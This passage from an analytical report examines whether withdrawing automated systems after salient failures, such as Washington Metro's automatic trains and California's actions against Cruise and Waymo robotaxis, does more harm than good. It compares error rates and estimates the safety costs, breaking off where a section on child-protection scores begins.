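Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how one vivid case can dominate a public debate. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example. Each person who voices alarm makes the example easier to recall, and others take the growing alarm as evidence of danger. People who disagree may then keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, which keeps contrary evidence out of the discussion. On a hospital board, two members who privately think an AI's record is good could each read the other's silence as agreement that the hospital should drop it.

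One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. An American television programme linked it to childhood cancer in 1989, parents and schools threw out apples, and the manufacturer soon stopped selling it for food crops. Kuran and Sunstein think the alarm far exceeded the evidence. But the Environmental Protection Agency also regarded Alar as a probable carcinogen and wanted it off the market, so a cascade may exaggerate a real danger. Histories like this are field evidence, but researchers chose them because the alarm spread, so they do not show how often a vivid failure fades without a cascade.

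### Betrayal aversion

Some people reject a safer product because it might cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The law professor Jonathan Koehler and the marketing professor Andrew Gershoff call this betrayal aversion. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes Koehler and Gershoff's original 2003 experiment, in which participants chose between two cars that were identical except for their airbags. With one airbag, the chance of dying in a serious accident was 2%. With the other, it was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the force of the airbag would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived.

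ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds* reports that most participants avoided the safer of two cars because its airbag could kill the driver. In 10,000 serious accidents, 101 drivers would die in the safer car, including one killed by the airbag, and about 200 would die in the other.

Koehler and Gershoff later ran five more experiments, with 120 to 246 people in each, to find out what weakens the reaction. Time's *Why People Reject Things That Keep Them Safe* reports that in one, the extra 0.01% risk came either from the force of the airbag or from its failure to open. More people chose the deadlier car when the risk came from the airbag's force. Graphs of the risks made people more likely to choose the safer car, but some aversion remained. *Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reports that positive imagery also helped, and that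 participants chose the safer option more often when deciding for somebody else.

The finding about deciding for others matters most for institutions because it suggests that officials, who always decide for others, feel less betrayal aversion than the public they answer to. The difference between an airbag that kills and one that fails to open suggests that a robotaxi that hits a pedestrian would provoke more betrayal aversion than a program that misses a tumour, even if the tumour is just as deadly.

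Research on trust between people complicates this prediction. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) offered people in six countries gambles with the same odds and payoffs, in which either another person or chance decided the outcome. People generally wanted better odds to rely on another person than on chance. If passengers see a robotaxi's errors as bad luck and a driver's as carelessness, betrayal aversion could favour the machine. But preferences varied widely in the experiment by Aimone and colleagues, where 45% of the 56 students wanted better odds from a person than from chance and 32% wanted the reverse. The evidence on betrayal aversion also comes from laboratory choices, and airbags are more like an AI safety system than a money game is.

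### One order can stop every copy

An official under pressure to act after an AI error has an obvious step to take, because one order can suspend the whole system. California needed one order to take every driverless Waymo off its freeways. It could not do the same with human drivers, whose errors come from millions of separate people. After a similar human error, an official can discipline one person, and few would suggest ending human driving or human medicine.

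Japan's nuclear industry is a large field example of this concentration. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011, the country's nuclear plants stopped operating, and power companies burned more fossil fuel instead. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), found that electricity prices rose, households used less power, and more people died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident had. Their comparison doesn't account for any reduction in the risk of another accident, so it doesn't settle whether closing the plants was a mistake.

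When there are few suppliers, a regulator can also restrict a fleet's speed or roads as easily as it can ban the fleet. Concentration therefore explains why a regulator can stop an AI system, but one of the other explanations must account for why it chooses to stop the system completely.

### When the caution is reasonable

An institution may deserve more blame for an AI's error than for an employee's. A hospital may use one screening program to read a million scans, so it has a stronger duty to test the program than to test any single doctor. If proper testing would have revealed the fault, the extra blame is fair, and it gives hospitals a reason to test. Koehler and Gershoff argued in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005) that avoiding safety products that might cause the harm they are meant to prevent can be a sensible rule. Airbag makers would have less reason to eliminate the one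 death in 10,000 that an airbag causes if people treated it like any other death. But a hospital's duty of care also covers its decision to withdraw a program, and patients harmed by staff errors after the withdrawal have a claim on it too.

Public trust can affect how well a system works. Cambridge Judge Business School describes another study in which people who believed they were describing symptoms to an AI, rather than a doctor, gave poorer reports. Such distrust would make a good system less accurate in use. Patients may also avoid screening if an AI will read their scans. Suppose 60 in every 10,000 people invited for screening have a tumour, and the AI would find 48 of them and human readers 40. If more than one in six people refused to attend because of the AI, the screening programme would find more tumours with human readers. A manager who went back to human readers on that evidence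 would be right, although letting objectors choose a human reader would probably do better still.

An institution that knows neither its AI's error rate nor its staff's can defend a pause, since caution has proved right before when data were poor. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the American distributor of the sedative thalidomide for better safety evidence while other countries were selling it. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and Kelsey's delay spared the United States most of that harm. The defence weakens as the months pass, because the institution could be collecting the missing data. Once later diagnoses have shown which tumours its staff missed, a hospital that has reverted could run the retired program on a year of stored scans and compare how many tumours each caught. That would also identify some of the patients whom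 the reversion harmed, and given the mock jurors' verdicts, the hospital's lawyers might well advise against it.

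## Washington Metro's fifteen years of manual driving

The Washington Metro stopped running its trains automatically in 2009, after a fatal crash, and did not resume until December 2024. Automatic train operation is much older than today's AI. The subway has had it since opening in 1976, and it follows fixed rules and learns nothing from data. The case is still relevant because Metro has run the same lines both ways, and its safety overseer has counted errors before and after the return to automatic operation.

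### Driving trains and keeping them apart

Metro's train protection equipment keeps trains apart. It sends a current through each section of track, called a track circuit. A train's wheels alter the current, which shows that the section is occupied. The equipment then sends every train a speed command based on what is ahead. A train that receives no command must stop, and the operator needs permission by radio to move it.

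Automatic train operation is a separate system that drives the train, accelerating and braking within the speed commands and stopping at the platform. In manual mode the operator drives, but the speed commands still come from the track circuits. The GW Hatchet reports that in automatic mode operators stay in the cab to work the doors, make announcements and monitor the track.

### The collision at Fort Totten

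On June 22, 2009, a Red Line train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the moving train's operator, and 52 went to hospital, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Metro switched to manual driving soon afterwards.

The NTSB found that a track circuit had failed, so the control system could no longer detect the stopped train. Tyson (2010) writes in the Washington Post that the system then directed the second train to advance at full speed. Two work crews had been at the site in the five days before the crash, and the right test would have shown them that the circuit was not detecting trains. Metro had developed that test after a near-collision in 2005 but had not widely adopted it.

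Manual driving would probably not have prevented the collision. Drivers normally follow the speed command, and the failed circuit would have sent a driver the same command it sent the automatic system. The best safety argument for the switch is that a driver working the controls may watch the track more closely than one supervising a machine, and might have braked a little sooner. But the moving train already had an operator in the cab, and AFRO's *Metro crash explained finally* notes that the stopped train was in manual mode.

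In June 2024, when drivers were still operating every train, a false speed command led to a smaller incident. *Red Signal Overruns* (2025), a review by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), describes how maintenance staff tested signalling equipment near King Street station with the wrong set-up. The equipment sent an approaching train a command of 55 miles an hour although the signal was red. The driver passed the signal and continued through the junction without checking the rails, damaging a switch.

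Metro stopped automatic driving because of a visible failure, as the argument about reversion requires. The failure was strong evidence against the track circuits, which manually driven trains also needed, but poor evidence against automatic driving. Manual driving was a sensible precaution while nobody knew which component had failed. That reason largely disappeared in July 2010, when the NTSB published its findings.

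### Why the return took so long

Metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, says the crash "paralyzed" plans for further automation for many years, according to ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026). The NTSB also blamed a weak safety culture and ineffective oversight, according to RT&S's *NTSB cites track circuit failure and WMATA's lack of safety culture*. An agency with those failings would have struggled to persuade people that its trains should drive themselves again, whatever the cause of the crash.

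Metro was probably also under little pressure to return to automatic operation. When a driver ran a red signal, Metro took that driver off duty and often ordered retraining, and nobody had reason to blame the 2009 switch to manual driving.

Once Metro decided to return to automatic operation, it had to complete a safety certification process and get the commission's agreement for each line. For the last three lines alone, it evaluated more than 1,300 station stops and qualified 299 of 304 operators. The Red Line switched back on December 15, 2024, followed by the Green and Yellow Lines on May 23, 2025, and the Blue, Orange and Silver Lines on June 15.

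The expansion almost stalled in April 2025. Trains in automatic mode kept stopping beyond the end of the platform, an error called a station overrun. WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service* reports about 220 overruns on the Red Line since December, compared with 144 on the whole system in 2023. The commission opposed extending automation to other lines.

It did not order the Red Line back to manual driving, however, and within weeks it accepted the expansion on conditions. These included software changes, extra protection for track workers near platforms, and disabling a button that let operators cancel a station stop. Metro also keeps manual driving for bad weather, for trains sharing a single track, and for places where crews are working.

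### Overruns and red signals per station stop

The 220 overruns and the 144 should be compared with the total number of stops. Metro's Sundaram (2025) counted 1,158,288 automatic stops on the Red Line between December 15 and June 3, or about 6,800 a day, in *Automatic Train Operations Update*. A commission engineer in FOX 5 DC's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns* put the Red Line at just over a quarter of the system. The whole system would then make about 27,000 stops a day, or 10 million a year. This estimate is rough and probably a little low because it leaves out Red Line stops in manual mode.

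Running a red signal is the more dangerous error, since it can put a train in the path of another. *Update on Red Signal Violations* (2016), by the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority, which runs Metro, lists 58 violations from 2012 through 2015, or about 14 a year. Most violations happen where automatic operation is unavailable. The commission examined all 42 from January 2021 to spring 2025 and found that 23 involved maintenance vehicles or happened in rail yards, and 13 happened on the main line in conditions that rule out automatic driving. Automatic operation could have prevented the remaining six.

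| Error | Manual driving | Automatic operation |
|---|---|---|
| Station overruns per million stops | About 15 (2023) | About 200 (Red Line, first six months); about 280 (all lines, by June 2026) |
| Red-signal violations that automatic operation could prevent, per million stops | About 0.14 (2021 to spring 2025) | None in about 11 million stops |

WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) gives the latest overrun rate, an average of 7.5 a day. Metro often presents its record as a percentage, which makes the difference from manual driving look small. Red Line trains stop at the correct marker 99.98% of the time, compared with more than 99.998% for drivers in 2023. Drivers overran about one stop in 70,000, while the automatic system now overruns about one in 3,600.

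The commission's counts of overruns disagree. WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025) gives 580 for June 2025 alone, against 13 in June 2024. WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) gives 538 for the ten months to late October 2025, against 111 in the same months of 2024. One month can't have more overruns than the ten months that include it, so the two reports must count differently or one of them is wrong. Depending on the report, overruns rose about fivefold or more than fortyfold. Metro's average of 7.5 a day is about nineteen times the 2023 rate.

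The clean record on red signals is limited evidence that automatic operation reduces violations. At the manual rate, 11 million stops would produce about 1.5 preventable violations, so Metro would have none about one time in five even if automatic operation made no difference. Sundaram also contrasts the Red Line's clean first six months with three violations on lines still in manual mode, but some or all of those may have happened where no train could have run automatically. The design is stronger evidence of improvement. An automatic train does not move without a speed command, and under normal conditions the equipment sends no command to pass a red signal. Automatic operation would not protect against a false command like the one at King Street.

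### Why the two errors moved in opposite directions

Drivers stop at platforms by judging distance and braking, which they practise hundreds of times a week. The automatic system relies on technology from the 1960s, which Paul Smith, the commission's director of system engineering, called "very much antiquated" in WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow*. WMSC's *Minutes* (2026) for March attribute the overruns to several factors, including the cars' braking, their software and the condition of the track.

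Of the first 133 overruns on the Red Line, 119 happened in automatic mode. Metro traced two potential causes to buttons that operators were pressing, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). Operators got new instructions, and the Green and Yellow Lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days of automatic running, compared with 40 on the Red Line.

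Metro also raised train speeds when it brought automation back, to as much as 75 miles an hour in places where the limit had been 59. It later cut the approach speed at Arlington Cemetery station from 65 to 50 to reduce overruns. The before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effects of automation and higher speeds, and nobody has separated them.

Red-signal violations usually come from lapses of attention or misunderstood instructions. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026) describes a driver whose train lost speed commands in September 2025 and who received permission to move slowly up to a red signal. The driver was watching the right side of the track, where most Metro signals stand, but this one was on the left, and the train stopped 603 feet past it. Automatic trains don't rely on a driver seeing signals, but this trip couldn't have been automatic because a train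 without speed commands has to be driven manually.

Passengers notice an overrun at once, because the doors may not open where they are waiting, but they may never learn that their train has passed a red signal. In July 2024 a commission employee who was listening to Metro's radio traffic noticed a possible violation near Brentwood. By the time Metro confirmed it, more than an hour after the events began, the driver had finished work and left. Overruns, which automation made more common, were therefore much more visible to riders, reporters and the commission than the red-signal violations it can prevent.

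### The record in 2026

The commission still treats overruns as a significant safety concern. Many of them involve the 7000-series cars. In May 2026, WMSC recorded that Metro was extending a software update from 32 cars to 64. A month later, commissioners said the new software was helping but did not seem to be a complete fix, according to WMSC's *Minutes* (2026).

Red-signal violations are also up, although Metro reports none in automatic mode. There were 11 in the first half of 2026 and 12 in all of 2025, according to WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026). From 2021 through 2025, Metro averaged about five every six months. At that rate, chance alone would produce 11 or more in about one half-year in a hundred, but at the higher rate of 2024 and 2025 it would do so in about one in fifteen. Drivers may also be losing practice, because they now work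 the controls mainly in awkward situations that automation can't handle, but nobody has tested that explanation. The commission checked seven occasions in June when a train lost its speed commands and found that one driver had gone ahead without asking permission.

The most serious recent collision also happened outside automatic operation. In April 2026 a maintenance vehicle pushing a flat car hit the rear of a passenger train at Metro Center, and the NTSB is investigating.

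### Whether automatic operation was net safer

The answer depends on how bad an overrun is compared with running a red signal. Clarke told the transit authority's board in May 2025 that overruns are a reliability problem and "not a safety issue" (WTOP, *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines*, 2025). The commission disagrees, warning that a train running past the platform could hit track workers or leave passengers unable to get out in an emergency (WMSC, 2026). In January 1996, a train overran the platform at Shady Grove in a blizzard and struck a parked train, killing the operator. The NTSB traced that crash to the computer-controlled braking.

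At current rates, automatic operation causes about 260 more overruns per million stops than manual driving and prevents at most 0.14 red-signal violations. It is safer only if the average violation does more than about 1,900 times as much harm as the average overrun. That is quite possible, since most overruns delay a few passengers and a violation can cause a collision. But the commission's timeline of major events lists no fatal train collision during the years of manual driving, despite more than a hundred red-signal violations, so the average violation also does little harm. The difference in safety is probably small, and the available counts are not enough to tell which way of driving is safer.

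The long withdrawal may also have caused some of today's overruns, so the current rate may be a poor guide to what would have happened if Metro had kept automatic driving. The 7000-series cars entered service in 2015, when every train was in manual mode, and the commission says they had run little in automatic mode before the systemwide launch. If automatic driving had continued, Metro would have had to solve the braking problems as the cars arrived.

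If the rate since 2021 is typical, automatic operation could have prevented roughly 20 of the red-signal violations during the fifteen years of manual driving, but there is no sign that any of them killed a passenger. The clearer losses were time and money. Metro reports that since automatic operation returned, the average trip has become a minute and a half shorter and the operating cost per mile has fallen from $13.25 to $12.38. In April 2026 its board backed a plan of nearly $1 billion to upgrade the Red Line, which could allow trains to run with nobody in the cab by 2033.

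## Robotaxi suspensions in California

Robotaxis are easier to compare with human drivers than Washington's automatic trains are, because police and insurers already count crashes on the same streets. California has taken action against two robotaxi companies after public failures. In October 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Cruise never again carried passengers without a driver. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from freeways but left its city service running.

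### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after that kind of crash. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

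A human driver therefore started the crash, and few drivers could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. But dragging her was a blatant error by the software. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive person would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

Cruise's staff met state and federal officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that employees knew about the dragging before the meetings but did not mention it. They relied on the full video to show it, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the end.

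On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about its technology, and it cited an unreasonable risk to the public. Cruise could still test with a person behind the wheel and apply to get the permits back.

Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need to grow in a competitive market. By then Cruise's cars were back on the road in a few cities, with staff behind the wheel.

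### Cruise's crash rate

In September 2023 Cruise said that over its first million driverless miles its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and 74% fewer collisions with a risk of meaningful injury. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech worked with the company to build the human benchmark from 5.6 million miles of ride-hail trips. Ride-hail drivers are a good comparison because they are the people most likely to drive a robotaxi's passengers if the service is suspended.

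A million miles is too short a distance to show much about severe harm, however. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco its cars serve. At that rate, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the roughly five million driverless miles that Cruise reported shortly before the suspension. Cruise had at least one, the October crash, but these counts are too small to distinguish a good system from a bad one.

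The best outside evidence also does not settle the matter. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 in which the automation was driving, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Fifty of those involved Cruise. The researchers could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because only Waymo had disclosed its mileage.

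A rough calculation shows how much that gap matters. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. In the study, this was 68% below the human rate, which was therefore about 4 per million. If all 50 of Cruise's crashes happened in its five million driverless miles, its rate was 10 per million. If only 20 did, and the rest happened with a safety driver in the car, its rate was also about 4. San Francisco's human rate is probably higher than the average for the four cities in the study, which would make Cruise's record look better by comparison. So its cars could have been considerably worse than human drivers or somewhat better.

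### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble in 2026 came from one fault that kept returning. The table gives the sequence.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
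| June | | Waymo recalls 3,871 cars and updates their software |
| Late July | Freeway rides begin to return | |
| October 1 to early November | Eleven more entries into closed lanes | Waymo updates the software again on November 6 |
| November 11 | | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from California freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides in every market |
| November 19 | | Waymo files two further recalls, covering 4,488 cars |

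The April and May details come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a safety defect. Waymo owns the cars and repairs them by sending out new software. Journalists called November's halt the second of the year, but the form also records the restriction in April.

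The form lists two causes, which could occur together. Sometimes the car failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone. The June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. It also improved their response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

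Waymo told the regulator that it began to resume freeway operations on June 25. Passengers seem to have waited another month, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) dates the return to late July. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger from the May incident who "felt utterly helpless" and described the car going through cones, swerving around trucks and speeding away from the police. Nobody was hurt, but the fault endangered passengers as well as road crews.

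Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in the autumn, after the June repair. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a federal recall notice that lists at least eight such entries between October 1 and November 6. In this account, Waymo then updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and three cars entered a coned-off closure a few days later. But ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying that three cars entered the closure on November 5, the day before the update. Either there were two such incidents within a week, or one of the dates is wrong. The June repair failed in either case, but if there was only one incident, on November 5, it happened before the latest update and doesn't show that the update failed.

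The November recalls suggest that the problem is wider than Waymo thought in June. The June recall covered only cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, and InsideEVs reported in *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* that the new sixth-generation vans should not be affected. Wilkins reports that the autumn entries involved both generations. The November recalls cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already repaired the hand-signal fault when it filed, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. It had no final repair for the closed-lane fault as of November 28.

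### Why failures after a repair count for more

Waymo says it evaluates every new software release against approval criteria before putting it on the road. The June software repair went through some version of that process, but cars entered closed lanes again within months, so the process missed this fault at least once.

Crash statistics reach regulators late. In November 2026, Waymo's public safety figures ran only to June. Until newer figures come out, a regulator has to rely on the company's own testing.

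Another repair is in doubt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a Waymo that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo released new software that November. Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that a year later NHTSA opened an investigation into that repair. The investigation doesn't establish that the repair failed, but having two repairs in doubt makes it harder to attribute the freeway entries to bad luck.

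Even so, the June repair may have made the fault much rarer. Waymo had 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn, each over about six weeks. If its freeway mileage had tripled in between, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than two-thirds. Waymo could test this by publishing its freeway miles for each period. The entries also come in clusters (seven cars on one day in May), so the 24 entries may reflect far fewer separate mistakes.

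### Waymo's crash record and its critics

Waymo bases its safety case on city driving. It reports that through June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, or about 183 instead of 1,024. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58. The figures count every crash involving a Waymo, regardless of fault. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were down 93%, and those involving cyclists were down 86%.

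The insurers' institute gives the strongest outside support. Its study, which covered only about 50 million miles, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, nearly the same as Waymo's figure. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage and on crash reports that companies file with the federal regulator, but they decided for themselves which crashes to count and had no stake in Waymo's success.

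Agreement between the two weakens when they compare cities:

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo against human drivers (Waymo, to June 2026) | Police-reportable crashes, Waymo against human drivers (IIHS, 2021 to 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |

Waymo's San Francisco results are its best of any city in one column but mediocre in the other, partly because the columns measure different things. Minor collisions are common in a dense city and seldom injure anybody, so a car can avoid most injuries there and still have many minor collisions. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. This is reasonable because it matches the streets the cars use, but it probably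 raises the human rate that Waymo compares itself with, so the size of its advantage in any one city depends on the choice of method.

*Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, October 2026) reported on a new comparison that found the widest gap between robotaxis and human drivers in Phoenix. That fits the institute's ranking but conflicts with Waymo's, in which Phoenix comes third of these four cities. Every ranking shows the cars to be safer than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the disagreement there is about how much safer. A regulator deciding about one city would need that city's figures, and the early ones for Austin were too sparse to use.

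Other critics accept the figures but object to the standard. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating human drivers is too easy a test. Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to justify expansion. By Waymo's own count, its cars are already about 19 times safer on serious injuries and between five and six times safer on all injuries. A high standard makes sense as a goal for cities, but if a regulator withdrew the cars, the human driving that Streetsblog dislikes would mostly replace them.

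Another objection is that robotaxis sometimes drive empty, with no occupants who could be injured. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes in which any car's airbag deployed were also down 82%, so empty trips can't explain much of the advantage.

Empty driving does add miles, though. Waymo argues that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused more crashes than it prevented, which it considers unrealistic. The company understates its case, because at 18% of the human crash rate, its cars would have to drive between five and six miles for every human mile they replaced before crashes increased.

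### Freeways and closed lanes

None of these figures covers freeways, where Waymo's service has had little chance to accumulate enough miles for a comparison. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and has since restricted freeway driving three times.

If human drivers have 0.1 serious-injury crashes per million freeway miles, Waymo would have to drive 30 million freeway miles without such a crash to show that it was at least as safe, by the rule of three. The 0.1 figure is a guess. It is half the human rate on the city streets in Waymo's benchmark, because freeways are usually safer per mile. If a tenth of Waymo's roughly four million weekly miles were on freeways, reaching 30 million would take about 75 weeks without a pause.

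Even then, a crash rate might miss the danger to road crews. Nobody reported an injury in any of the 24 entries into closed lanes, but the 95% upper bound on the chance of an injury is still about 12% per entry, and higher if each cluster of entries counts as one mistake. Workers on a closed freeway lane have little protection from a car that enters it at speed. A 1% chance of death or serious injury per entry would be intolerable to them, yet the first 24 entries would very probably pass without either.

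Human drivers also enter closed work zones, but how often is effectively unknown. About 900 people a year have died in crashes in American work zones recently, most of them drivers and passengers, but those records cover only crashes. A driver who enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anyone usually leaves no record, whereas Waymo's cars record every trip. Waymo's cars could therefore enter closed work zones more or less often per mile than human drivers do.

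The Highway Patrol incident is a small example of the right comparison, between a robotaxi and human drivers in the same situation at the same time. On November 6, two patrol cars were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway so that debris could be cleared. Dnistran writes that all the human drivers stayed behind the patrol cars, while the Waymo tried to get past. One filmed event proves little, partly because people share the video when a robotaxi drives badly. But the same method would work at construction sites. On May 18, seven Waymos drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area, and camera footage from the closures could show how many human drivers passed the same cones and how many drove through them.

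### A narrower operating domain

Cruise lost the right to run driverless cars anywhere in California, but the order against Waymo was much narrower. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. People have taken back only freeway driving, where the fault occurs, much like giving the old scanner's images to human readers and leaving the rest to the AI.

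The order applies only in California, but Waymo chose to pause freeway rides nationwide, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The rides had been available in five of the company's 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Public pressure may have influenced the decision, but a company that knows its software has an unrepaired fault has its own reasons to keep its cars off freeways.

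The DMV has announced no date for reviewing the order, so the limit could become permanent by default. The restriction also bars driverless testing on California freeways, so the company will have to gather evidence with specialists behind the wheel, in simulation or in other states.

### What the freeway pause may cost

The safety loss depends on what riders do instead. Some hail a human driver or take their own car. Others stay in a Waymo that uses city streets, take a train, or don't travel. Only the trips that move to human drivers expose people to the human crash rate, and nobody has published a breakdown of what riders do.

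The pause also prevents entries into closed lanes, so the estimate needs two parts:

extra serious crashes = freeway miles moved to human drivers × (human rate − Waymo's rate) − entries avoided × chance that an entry causes a serious injury

Waymo says its cars drive more than four million miles a week in total. The spring pause lasted about ten weeks, so twelve weeks is a reasonable guess for this one. At the autumn pace of eleven entries in about six weeks, a twelve-week pause would avoid about 22 entries. The other inputs are assumptions.

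| | Favourable to the pause | Middle | Unfavourable to the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway share of Waymo's miles | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Share of those miles that moves to human drivers | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Human rate minus Waymo's, serious crashes per million miles | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Chance that an entry causes a serious injury | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Result over twelve weeks | About 1 serious crash prevented | About 0 | About 2.4 extra serious crashes |

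The middle column is near zero because of the values chosen for it, and a different guess about the danger of each entry would raise or lower it. The range is more useful than this middle value. It includes zero, and even its worst end is a small number of crashes. The most valuable measurement would be the chance that an entry hurts somebody. If that chance is above about 1%, the pause does more good than harm under the middle assumptions.

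### Both cases against the five premises

| Premise | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo on freeways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The system was net safer | Unknown | Unknown on freeways, well supported on city streets |
| A salient failure led to the withdrawal | Partly. The crash started the inquiry, and Cruise's disclosures were among the stated grounds | Partly. The main ground was a repeated fault, and the filmed incident contributed |
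| The failure carried little information | No. It revealed a defect in every car and damaged trust in the company's own reports | No. It showed that a repair had not worked |
| The worse process ran for long enough to matter | Possibly. The service never returned | Not yet |
| Avoidable harm followed | Unproven | Unproven, and the pause may have prevented harm |

Cruise is the harder case to judge because its service ended for good. If its cars had been as safe as Waymo's in San Francisco (0.02 serious crashes per million miles, against 0.39 for human drivers) and had kept driving five million miles a year, suspending them would have led to nearly two additional serious crashes a year. But Cruise never demonstrated such a safety record, and the estimate assumes that human drivers took over every trip, although Waymo stayed in San Francisco and expanded there. The state did not treat Cruise's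 failure as evidence against Waymo, whereas people in the experiments on algorithmic transference tended to generalise from one algorithm's failure to others.

GM, not the DMV, permanently ended Cruise's robotaxi service. Cruise lost a year of driverless service to the suspension, which must have made the business harder to fund. But other robotaxi companies were growing when GM withdrew, and the state had left Cruise a way to resume service.

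By 2026, however, Waymo was the only company with a deployment permit for automated cars, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. If the state removed Waymo's cars from city streets as well as freeways, human drivers would take over nearly all of the trips. The same calculation for a full national shutdown, with four million miles a week and a difference of 0.20 serious crashes per million miles, gives nearly ten additional serious crashes in twelve weeks. Such a shutdown would meet the first premise, which the freeway order does not. It would be a harmful return to human driving unless the fault in the freeway software also appeared on city streets.

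## Child-protection scores and gunshot detection

Unlike car crashes, mistakes in child protection often leave no record. Often nobody finds out when staff dismiss a report and a parent later hurts the child, and nobody logs an error when staff investigate a harmless family.

### How a hotline decides which reports to investigate

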